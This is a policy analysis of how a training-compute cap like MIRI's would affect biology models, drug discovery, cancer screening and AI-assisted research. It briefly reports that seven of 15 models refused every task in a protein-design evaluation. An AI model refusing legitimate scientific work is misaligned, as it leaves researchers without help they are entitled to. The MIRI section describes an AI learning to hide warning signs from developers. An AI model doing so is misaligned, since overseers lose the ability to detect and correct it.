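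| Model | Main data | Training FLOP | Share of a 10^24 cap | A new run of this size under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 or 3 (version not specified) | Protein structures | About 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.5% | Needs approval |
| Evo 2, 7-billion version | DNA | About 9 × 10^22, by the rule | 9% | Needs approval |
| xTrimo, 100 billion | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 60% | Needs approval |
| ESM3, 98 billion | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 107% | Banned |
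| EDEN, 28 billion (2026) | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 | 195% | Banned |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 225% | Banned |

Every model in the table would be legal under a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

The banned models exceed the cap by a factor of about two at most, so their developers could have trained something similar within it. On the same data, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a version of Evo 2 with 18 billion parameters. The full model did better than the 7-billion-parameter version on some tests, such as predicting how quickly cells break down RNA messages, but the smaller one was good enough for Brixi and colleagues to use in several of their main analyses. If methods for biology models improved threefold a year, the older estimate for language models, a capped developer could match Evo 2 within nine months, though nobody seems to have measured that rate for biology.

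EDEN shows what a model of this size can contribute. Given only a short stretch of human DNA, it designed enzymes meant to insert a gene at that spot. At every disease-related site that Munsamy and colleagues tried, some of the enzymes worked. Of the 33 small proteins EDEN designed to kill bacteria, 32 did so in the laboratory. All of these designs would need much more work before they could become medicines. Munsamy and colleagues tested only the large model's designs, so we can't tell from their results how many a model half the size would have got right.

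MIRI's rules on methods might be a greater obstacle than its compute cap. Evo 2 uses a new architecture that trains up to three times as fast as a standard one when the inputs are very long. This architecture would have been too new for the approved list, and reviewers would have had reason to hesitate to add it, because it might handle long documents as quickly as long strings of DNA. Techniques also pass from language models to biological ones, as with EDEN, whose architecture follows that of Meta's language model Llama 3.

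### Narrow tools and general agents

People who want to slow general-purpose AI often point to AlphaFold, whose second version led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. They argue that most of AI's contribution to science so far has come from tools like this, which have little in common with chatbots, and that governments could therefore hold back chatbots and speed up the tools. On the figures above, the cap would spare most such tools even without an exemption.

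Their opponents expect AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and could replace workers in many jobs. A discovery reaches patients only after people have developed, manufactured and delivered it. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale liquid helium production. An AI that is good only at medicine would face the same kind of obstacle. These critics add that agents are both useful and dangerous because they can do almost anything, so a rule cannot remove the danger and keep the usefulness.

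The helium example is good evidence that discovery tools alone won't transform medicine. It supports the case for general-purpose agents only if they can speed up the rest of the economy, including its physical industries, and whether they can is much harder to test. Protein design is a small part of medicine, but researchers have observed language models and specialised tools working together there.

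The most detailed laboratory results come from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Anthropic asked two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran publicly available specialised models to generate and screen candidates, and selected the final designs. Two outside companies then made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Adaptyv, one of the two companies, has released the sequences and measurements.

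Claude's success rate was between 22% and 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10–15%. The comparison is loose because the typical rate comes from other teams' work on other targets. For one target, RBX1, 3.7% of the designs entered in an earlier competition had bound, while Mythos Preview reached 40%. Anthropic did not give the same specialised models and chips to a human expert or a simple script, so its experiment shows that the combination of Claude, specialised models and chips works well, but not how much each contributed.

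*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) reports that BoltzGen, a specialised protein design model, produced designs that scored about the same with or without a language-model agent in charge. An agent can steer a design program only through the inputs it accepts. A new program, Prompteina, accepts a wider range of instructions, and with an agent it scored higher than BoltzGen. The scores measure a computer model's confidence that the proteins will bind, and laboratory tests might rank the programs differently. The results suggest that a better specialised tool can make an existing agent more useful, which could help researchers working under a cap.

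In other studies, the language model has a larger role. Teneggi (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, connected one to Rosetta, a program that designs proteins using the laws of physics. The combined system matched specialised AI models and human experts on ordinary proteins, and it also worked with artificial building blocks that the specialised models cannot handle. Prompting alone was often not enough to get valid commands from the language model, so Teneggi had to build a structured environment around it. A training cap would restrict neither Rosetta nor this kind of engineering.

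Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, compared language models with 11 specialists on parts of a protein-design project, scoring each from 0 to 1. The specialists averaged 0.86 at running a design program, and the best general-purpose models did no better. The models did better than the specialists at planning the work (two of the strongest scored 0.88, against 0.55) and at choosing among finished designs (about 0.9, against 0.70). They did poorly at deciding which parts of a protein to change, with a best score of 0.30. Seven of the 15 models refused every task because of the potential for misuse, so users may lose access to some of these abilities even without a cap.

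The evidence is thin, but more time and computing seem to improve protein design at least as much as a better general-purpose model does. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) indicates that stronger agents choose much the same tools as weaker ones but check more carefully that a design meets the requirements before submitting it. In Anthropic's experiment, the more capable model, Mythos Preview, had a success rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6% when each worked on all its targets at once. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it took the targets one at a time, though it then had about three times as many chip-hours and a slightly different set of targets. Opus 4.8 also found binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation on which several expert groups have failed, while Mythos Preview found none.

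Users could keep all of that under a cap, since both Claude models already exist, but they might have to move their work to a monitored facility. The session that covered all the targets could use up to 12,500 H100-hours over 48 hours, or about 260 chips running at once. MIRI would let a laboratory keep only 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, and the same job would take about a month on those.

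The results so far therefore don't fully support either side of the dispute. Specialised models still do most of the molecular work in these projects, and language models replace days or weeks of an expert's labour in running them. A cap with a generous exemption for biology would let the specialised models improve while the language models stayed roughly as they are. That may be a small loss for designing a binder, but this is only an early step towards a drug, and it has an unusually clear test of success. The critics' argument is about the many other jobs on the way to a treatment, where no equivalent of AlphaFold exists.

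### General models that learn biology

The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the next amino acid when given the beginnings of 668 proteins from little-studied families. It repeated the test on shuffled copies to account for how well a model could score just by knowing which amino acids are common. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. Averaged over protein families, its advantage on real proteins was 45 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for ProGen3-3B, the best open protein language model that read the proteins in the same way.

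Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on protein sequences in bulk. He found that Claude does better on protein families with more known members, as protein language models do, and that it can predict proteins first published after its training ended. GPT and Gemini models showed almost no such ability. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and gives laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. General-purpose models may therefore be able to become good at protein tasks in more than one way.

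If general-purpose models overtake specialised ones, exempting the specialised ones from a cap will protect less of medicine's progress. Predicting the next amino acid is a narrow test, and doing well on it is weak evidence that a model would design better drugs. But the assumption that protein design needs only specialised models, and so would lose nothing under such a cap, is less safe now than it was in 2024.

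### Who would decide what counts as medical

An exemption needs a definition, and the 2023 executive order offers a precedent. It applied its lower threshold to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI pointed out at the time that a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP could include every known protein sequence without falling under that threshold, because most of its data would be ordinary text. Galactica, a scientific language model from Meta, had already been trained on both text and biological data, using more than 10^23 FLOP.

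That order made the rules stricter for biology, so developers had a reason to keep the share of biological data low. An exemption from a cap would give them a reason to raise it. If the exemption covered any model whose data were mostly biological, a company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 51% DNA and 49% ordinary text. The text would take 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 49 times what MIRI would allow. Even a requirement of 99% DNA would leave 10^24 FLOP for text, which is MIRI's entire limit for an ordinary model. A workable rule would have to cap the FLOP spent on non-biological data, whatever its share of the run.

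The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors some ways to catch such a scheme. The technical body can review the code and data in advance, demand copies of the model, and halt the run if the model develops worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues would also presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a biology laboratory would have good reason to seek authorisation first. Drug companies would, however, have to open trade secrets and patient records to an international body. The draft calls for supervised access, logs and protection against copying, but some companies would probably still prefer to train smaller models.

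Deliberate evasion may be less of a problem than honest disagreement about which models count as medical. A model that discusses a patient's symptoms with a doctor has to understand ordinary language, and medical journals are full of statistics, psychology and computer code, so the model has general abilities even though its purpose is medical. Epoch AI, which had nothing at stake, put Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category of its survey as the leading chatbots. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body's director-general would decide how to classify a model, and the American and Chinese governments could dismiss the director-general by agreement.

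A narrower exemption would be easier to enforce. One that covered only sequences and molecular structures, up to 10^25 FLOP, would allow every model in the table above. Inspectors could compare much of the training data with public databases to check that nobody had disguised text as DNA, though private collections such as Basecamp Research's would be harder to verify. The exemption would avoid most of the losses from capping specialised models, but it would not help a hospital or drug company waiting for a better general-purpose assistant.

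An exemption would also relax the rules for models that can themselves be dangerous. The 2023 order set its threshold for biology a thousand times lower than its general one because of that danger. In the 2026 survey, only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, or 1.4% excluding frontier language models. An exemption could require safeguards for approval, though MIRI's draft does not spell this out.

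### MIRI's medicine-only AI

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a far more ambitious idea than an exemption for DNA models. In its hypothetical scenario, governments have banned frontier AI everywhere except in one international project, which tries to get as much humanitarian benefit as it can while staying far from anything dangerous. MIRI expects most versions of such a project to end in human extinction if they succeeded in building a powerful biomedical AI, though it does not think every version must.

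In the version MIRI considers least bad, a weak AI would read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language, leaving out the papers' human authors, computer programming and anything else about the wider world. The project would then train a second AI on those facts alone, because the papers themselves reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them. MIRI guesses that knowledge of programming, AI research, human psychology and the theory of conflict makes an AI dangerous sooner than knowledge of medicine does, so an AI ignorant of those subjects might get further in medicine before it became a threat. The project would stop for good at the first warning sign, and MIRI says Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was already showing signs of that kind in 2024. MIRI speculates that the project might find cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before stopping.

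MIRI does not claim that restricting the training data would keep the AI narrow forever. Some medical problems require general intelligence, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually become more generally intelligent and could work out much of what the project had hidden from it. MIRI agrees with the critics who say that an AI's usefulness and danger come from the same source. They disagree about how much an AI could achieve in medicine before it becomes dangerous, and neither side offers a way to measure this.

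MIRI also objects that developers who see a warning sign usually try fixes until the sign disappears and then carry on, which may only teach the AI to hide the problem. MIRI says it would trust no more than about ten people to stop instead. It recognises that "only if our favourite researchers run it" is a poor basis for public policy, and concludes that it would "prefer not to try at all".

This note is in some tension with MIRI's own treaty, in which MIRI invites exemptions for medical technology. The two are compatible if the exemption is for models like Evo 2, which are trained only on DNA, and the warning is about systems that can reason through medical problems as well as people do. An estimate of what would be lost under MIRI's cap should make the same distinction. It can reasonably assume that regulators would exempt larger sequence models, but it should not assume they would exempt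 a general AI system that does medical research, because MIRI would advise against it.

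## Losses in drug discovery and medical care

A cap like MIRI's would allow most specialised biology models but block better general-purpose ones. How much medicine would lose therefore depends on what is holding up new treatments and whether a more capable general-purpose model would remove the obstacle. Drug development is a good place to look for such obstacles because every candidate drug goes through the same stages and analysts count the failures at each one.

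### From a target to an approved drug

A drug discovery project usually starts with a target, typically a protein whose activity researchers hope to change to treat a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it reaches the right tissue and has little effect on other proteins. They test the best candidates in cells and animals before giving them to people. Reaching an optimised molecule typically takes four to five years, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

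Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to check that it is safe and find a dose. Phase 2 is the first proper test of whether it works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then applies for approval to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

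The three phases of clinical trials should take about seven years at most, according to the usual FDA figures quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But the median was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, blames slow recruitment, long trials and the gaps between trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that those gaps grew by another three months in 2025.

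Most candidates fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Usual length | Share that pass | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule and animal tests | Four to five years to an optimised molecule | No standard figure | Suggesting targets, designing and screening molecules |
| Phase 1 | Several months | 47% | Predicting doses and side effects |
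| Phase 2 | Up to two years | 28% | Finding suitable patients and trial sites |
| Phase 3 | One to four years | 55% | The same, and managing data |
| Regulator's review | Usually under a year | 92% | Drafting documents |

Multiplying the four percentages gives 6.7%, so about one drug in fifteen that enters phase 1 reaches the market. A widely quoted 2014 estimate from Tufts University put the cost of each approved drug at about $2.6 billion. The healthcare investor Bijan Salehizadeh says in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) that the biggest costs are in phases 2 and 3. He expects AI to help there mostly with paperwork and statistics, and much less with running a trial at hundreds of sites.

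Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, finding a drug that acts on the mechanism, and getting that drug to the right patients. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second task and is now good at it. Data there are plentiful, and a laboratory can check an answer quickly. But a well-made molecule aimed at the wrong mechanism still fails, usually in phase 2 trials. Shaywitz (2026) describes Koller's argument in *AI in Drug R&D*, along with a 2026 analysis he wrote with Andreas Bender and others for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates across the whole process and found that success in trials, especially around phase 2, matters most.

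### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI, though there is no agreed definition of such a drug. The newest success rates come from *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). At small drug companies over the latest three years, 75% of the programmes that used AI passed phase 1, substantially more than at similar companies that did not use AI. In phase 2 they did about as well as their peers, and too few have finished phase 3 to calculate a meaningful success rate.

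An earlier count by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) showed the same pattern. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. Ten drugs are too few to estimate the phase 2 success rate precisely, since a 95% confidence interval around 4 out of 10 runs from 12% to 74%.

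*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, attributes the difference between the phases to what each one tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at making well-behaved molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has not yet improved the odds of success there. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* sets out Bender's less flattering explanation for the phase 1 result, which is that most AI programmes pursue familiar targets with familiar chemistry and so would run into fewer safety problems anyway. Roland's data fit this explanation, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. The 75% is also less remarkable than it looks, because by Norstella's figures the whole industry did better in 2006–08.

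Finding out whether AI raises the success rate in phase 2 will take a long time. An analyst would need about 170 finished programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 38% at the usual level of statistical significance. An analysis presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026 found 117 AI-assisted drugs that had entered trials, of which 8 had completed phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

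Rentosertib is the strongest case so far for using AI to choose a drug's target as well as its molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had previously linked its target, the protein TNIK, to fibrosis. The double-blind phase 2a trial by Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 mL more air after a full breath than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* (2025).

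A difference of almost 119 mL is encouraging, but the 71 patients were split into four groups of only about 18 each. Drug Discovery and Development reports that some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The phase 3 trial began dosing in September 2026 and will treat about 320 people for a year at 47 Chinese centres. The main results are due around October 2029.

Insilico's model needed much less training compute than the cap would allow. The company used reinforcement learning and a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network proposes molecules and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The drug entered phase 1 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, under a third of MIRI's limit, and a program for designing small molecules would have needed far less.

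Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval, but AI contributed less to its discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics found it in 2020 by simulating the physics of how molecules bind and using machine learning to help assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its target was already well established. Nimbus's research president rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". This discovery also came before any above-cap model existed, so none could have contributed.

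Takeda, the Japanese company that now owns zasocitinib, compared the drug with a placebo and an existing pill, apremilast, in two large, randomised, double-blind phase 3 trials. One trial enrolled 1,108 people, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, 69–71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, in a separate trial (Chu, 2026, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). The FDA expects to decide in early 2027 whether to approve it.

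A third drug, GB-0895, is an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI". In December 2025, Generate announced two phase 3 trials that plan to enrol 786 people each. A specialised antibody model from the years before that would almost certainly fall below the 10^24 FLOP limit, since the few biology models above it date from 2024 or later.

Several others have failed, mostly because they did not work well enough. Verge Genomics' AI-discovered drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). In that trial, a blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen. BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe in 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation. Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain was also safe. Half the patients on the high dose had smaller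 lesions, compared with 28% on placebo, but Recursion judged the evidence too weak and dropped the drug in May 2025. None of these projects seems to have depended on a frontier model either.

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to develop medicines using Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By mid-2026 it had not announced a drug candidate and had moved its target date for a first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, though neither a lack of money nor a limit on AI training was holding it back.

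Primack and Rychlewski use results like these to answer people who say that slowing the frontier would delay life-saving medicines. The record undercuts the claim that recent frontier models produced the drugs now in trials. But it can't show how useful those models are, because almost everything in late-stage trials comes from methods that date from 2022 or earlier. If the models of 2026 were far better at choosing targets, the phase 2 results would start to appear around 2030.

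### The value of speed and of better choices

How much an improvement helps depends heavily on where in drug development it comes. The IQVIA Institute expects companies to launch 70–80 new drugs a year worldwide over the next five years. The calculation below uses 75 as the baseline, with Norstella's pass rates, and assumes that the number of drugs entering phase 1 each year stays the same.

Halving a 4.5-year preclinical period would bring every later drug forward by 2.25 years. At 75 launches a year, the world would gain about 170 launches (2.25 × 75) ahead of schedule once the faster projects came through. The yearly number would then return to 75, because the same number of drugs would enter trials each year and fail at the same rate.

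Raising phase 2 success by ten percentage points, from 28% to 38%, would change the yearly number permanently:

0.47 × 0.38 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 9.0%

That is 36% more than the current 6.7%, or about 27 extra launches a year. After 6.3 years, these extra launches would equal the gain from halving preclinical time, and the advantage of better choices would grow every year after that. Companies would also have to pay for 36% more phase 3 trials.

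| Change | Launches per 100 drugs entering phase 1 | Launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 75 |
| Preclinical time halved | 6.7 | 75, plus about 170 once |
| Phase 2 success raised to 38% | 9.0 | 102 |
| Phase 1 success raised to 75% | 10.6 | 120 |

Bender's group is right that a percentage point gained in phase 2 is worth more than one gained in any other phase. But the last row shows that the 28-point improvement in phase 1 would be worth more than ten points in phase 2, if it were real and every company could match it. Both conditions are doubtful, because Roland's 75% comes from a small group of companies and a different dataset from Norstella's 47%, and that group's drugs may have had easier targets.

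Faster preclinical work could also lead to more drug launches if companies used it to put twice as many drugs into trials. But they would then have to pay for twice as many trials, and the IQVIA Institute reports that research funding was lower in 2025 than in 2024.

A training cap would probably take away none of the gain from halving preclinical time. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK to an optimised molecule. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the company puts its current average at 13 months from the start of a project to a candidate for trials, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. These figures come from the company, which has an interest in them, but it was already working this fast with small models. The phase 1 improvement, whatever caused it, also appeared in drugs developed without models trained above the cap.

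In phase 2, by contrast, no model of any size has been shown to help. Suppose that without a cap, a general-purpose model good enough at choosing targets and patients to raise phase 2 success by ten percentage points would arrive two years after the agreement's signing date. Suppose also that the frontier at signing is 10^26 FLOP, that uncapped training runs grow fourfold a year, and that methods improve threefold a year. If research stayed legal, developers under MIRI's ceiling would reach the same level 8.7 years after signing, and the 6.7-year delay would mean about 180 fewer launches. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the delay would be about five months and would mean about 11 fewer launches.

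Those figures assume that the whole improvement comes from the better model. If half of it came from new laboratory and patient data that existing models could use equally well, the losses would be about 90 and 6 launches. If the agreement stopped research on training methods, the loss would be 13 to 27 launches a year for as long as it lasted. In every case the losses would begin about ten years later, when the drugs would have come out of trials.

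The ten-point gain is invented, so these numbers are only as reliable as the case for expecting a gain of about that size. Koller would doubt that a better model could deliver it alone. She thinks biologists don't understand human disease well enough for existing data to contain the cures, and that an AI aimed at poorly measured biology may just produce failures faster. The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe, whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, isn't sure that anyone can clean up the existing cell data enough for AI to use. If Koller and Lowe are right, the money for raising phase 2 success should go to measuring more human biology, which a cap on training would not prevent.

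### The forecast that AI will cure most diseases

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He explained why in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of broadly useful discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A few talented people often make these discoveries, sometimes years after they first became possible. A very large number of AI systems, each more capable than a leading biologist and able to plan and direct experiments, might therefore make them at ten times the present rate or more. Biology could then achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

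Nearly all of that benefit would need training that MIRI's cap forbids. The AI that Amodei describes does not exist yet, and in June 2026 he thought it was likely to arrive if trends in computing and capability continued for another year or two. Anyone who accepts his forecast must therefore count most of the promised cures as a loss under the cap, though the loss may be very small if he is wrong.

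The simplest objection is that clinical trials take too long. At the 2025 median of 10 years, a drug that entered its first human trial today would reach patients at the end of 2036. Even if an AI found the right molecule for every major disease tomorrow, most of the cures would miss Amodei's deadline unless trials became much faster. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) notes that the process is deliberately slow to ensure that drugs are safe and effective. Some of the delay is also biological. Shaywitz observes that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster to show sooner whether a drug slows it.

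Amodei argued in 2024 that clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, and that better drugs would need less testing. A drug with a larger benefit can indeed be tested on fewer patients. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the spread of results among patients. Doubling the benefit therefore cuts the size of the trial by three quarters, for example from 400 patients in each group at d = 0.2 to 100 at d = 0.4.

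But a smaller trial isn't necessarily much quicker. Zasocitinib is about as favourable as cases get, because its benefit is large and doctors can see it on the skin within 16 weeks. It will still have taken six or seven years to get from discovery to an FDA decision. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial needs only 320 patients, but each must take the drug for a year, and the results are three years away. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia or slow ageing might have to follow patients for years, however well the drug works.

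In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed changing the rules as well. He puts the usual time in the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years, somewhat less than IQVIA's median, and warns that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overload it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of how the body handles a drug, which doses to test and whether it is toxic, so that companies could skip some animal tests and run smaller trials. He also suggests synthetic control arms, which replace some of the patients on placebo with data from earlier patients, and surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome such as survival. He wants more flexible routes to quick approval for drugs that work unusually well.

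This is a serious reply to the calendar objection. It depends most on surrogate endpoints, which are the main way to shorten a trial of a slow disease but are hard to establish. Shaywitz, who worked on such measurements at Merck, explains that someone has to show that the early signal predicts what happens to patients later, which means collecting data on both over many years. Companies have little reason to pay for that work when their competitors would benefit too. AI might find promising signals in existing records, but it can't create the years of follow-up needed to confirm them.

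Faster review would also help patients under a cap. If regulators and companies cut the median time from 10 years to 7 without approving worse drugs, they would bring forward three years of launches, or about 225 drugs, which is more than the 180 lost in the example above. Some of Amodei's reforms need no AI, and others could use models small enough to remain legal, though a few, such as replacing most animal tests, may have to wait for better models. A government could adopt the reforms along with a cap. However, they would increase the losses from the cap, because without it, good ideas from a frontier model would also reach patients sooner.

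Despite these hopes, Amodei has since argued for slowing down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but Amodei still thinks delaying the most capable models by a year or two would be worthwhile if developers used the time to make AI safer. MIRI's cap would impose a much longer delay, and Amodei says he does not want to halt training.

### Breast cancer screening

Some medical uses of AI already have better evidence than any AI-designed drug and hardly depend on frontier models. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI helped radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with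 the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, as is standard in much of Europe.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, without increasing false alarms. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, the news service ecancer reported in January 2026.

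The detection rate rose mostly because screening with AI found more cancers, and only partly because it missed fewer. For every 100 cancers in the comparison group, screening found about 74 and missed 26. If AI cut the number missed by 12%, to 23, a detection rate of 80.5% implies that screening with AI found about 95. AI therefore found about 21 more cancers but prevented only about 3 from being missed. Some of the others would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not test whether fewer women died. The radiologists' time saved is easier to value, particularly where radiologists are scarce.

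A training cap would take away almost none of this. The trial began enrolling women in April 2021, when GPT-3 was among the largest models, and it used commercial software built for this one task. Hospitals could keep using that software, and its makers could train new versions on more scans within MIRI's limits.

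## Losses in scientific research

A new drug has to pass years of trials before it helps anyone, however quickly an AI finds it, but researchers can use many scientific results right away. Mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as someone has checked the proof, and biologists can start work on a new family of enzymes the day they read about it. The most striking recent results of this kind come from general-purpose frontier models, and MIRI's cap would stop developers from building better ones.

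### What the models contribute

Researchers use general-purpose models to search the literature, suggest hypotheses, write code to analyse data and draft papers. An agent can do several of these tasks in a row. In Claude Science, a workbench that Anthropic sells to scientists, a coordinating agent has more than 60 prepared skills and database connections and can start other agents to help. When Anthropic announced partnerships with two American research institutes, Fortune (2026) described the aim as taking over the analysis and coordination that slow laboratories down, so that people could make the discoveries.

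Data analysis is the easiest of these to check. Anthropic gave Claude a short prompt and raw instrument files from a contract laboratory. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude worked out an undocumented file format and analysed the two datasets in 23 and 19 minutes. It calculated the purity of a compound as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

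People still do most physical experiments, though a few laboratories let a model choose the next experiment and have robots carry it out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5, a model from 2025, had tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures this way and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Mathematics doesn't need a laboratory, and a model can look for a proof and then write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

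Some improvements come from the software around a model. Anthropic describes a test in which several agents had to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were too unreliable, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers gave them a fixed retrieval program. A training cap would still allow that kind of improvement. *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes Biomni, an agent that works across many areas of biology and ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Agents such as Biomni could also keep running under a cap, but Biomni's users could not later switch to a much better model.

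One way to judge what research would lose under a cap is to imagine that governments had agreed to one at the end of 2025. Researchers would have kept the models that existed then, so a 2026 result would not count as a loss if one of those models could have produced it.

### The search for a CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Biologists already use reverse transcriptases as laboratory tools and in gene editing, so they have reason to look for more.

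Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain that they wanted a language model for the search because ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought of. An expert reading the DNA can notice them, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

The team gave Claude Mythos 5 a single instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The project took 949 sessions over 21.5 hours and used about 227,000 tokens per session (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The agents collected roughly 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible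 partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

The best find came from a secondary line of inquiry. An agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The repeats form an array of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 letters long, beside the enzyme's gene and a partner gene. CRISPR has a similar layout, in which the array stores the guides that direct the enzyme to its target, but the new system has none of the genes that usually accompany CRISPR.

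After that, people did all the laboratory experiments and directed a second phase of analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The experiments showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In earlier published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus evidently uses them, but in early October nobody knew what for. Yoon's team had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it could edit a gene.

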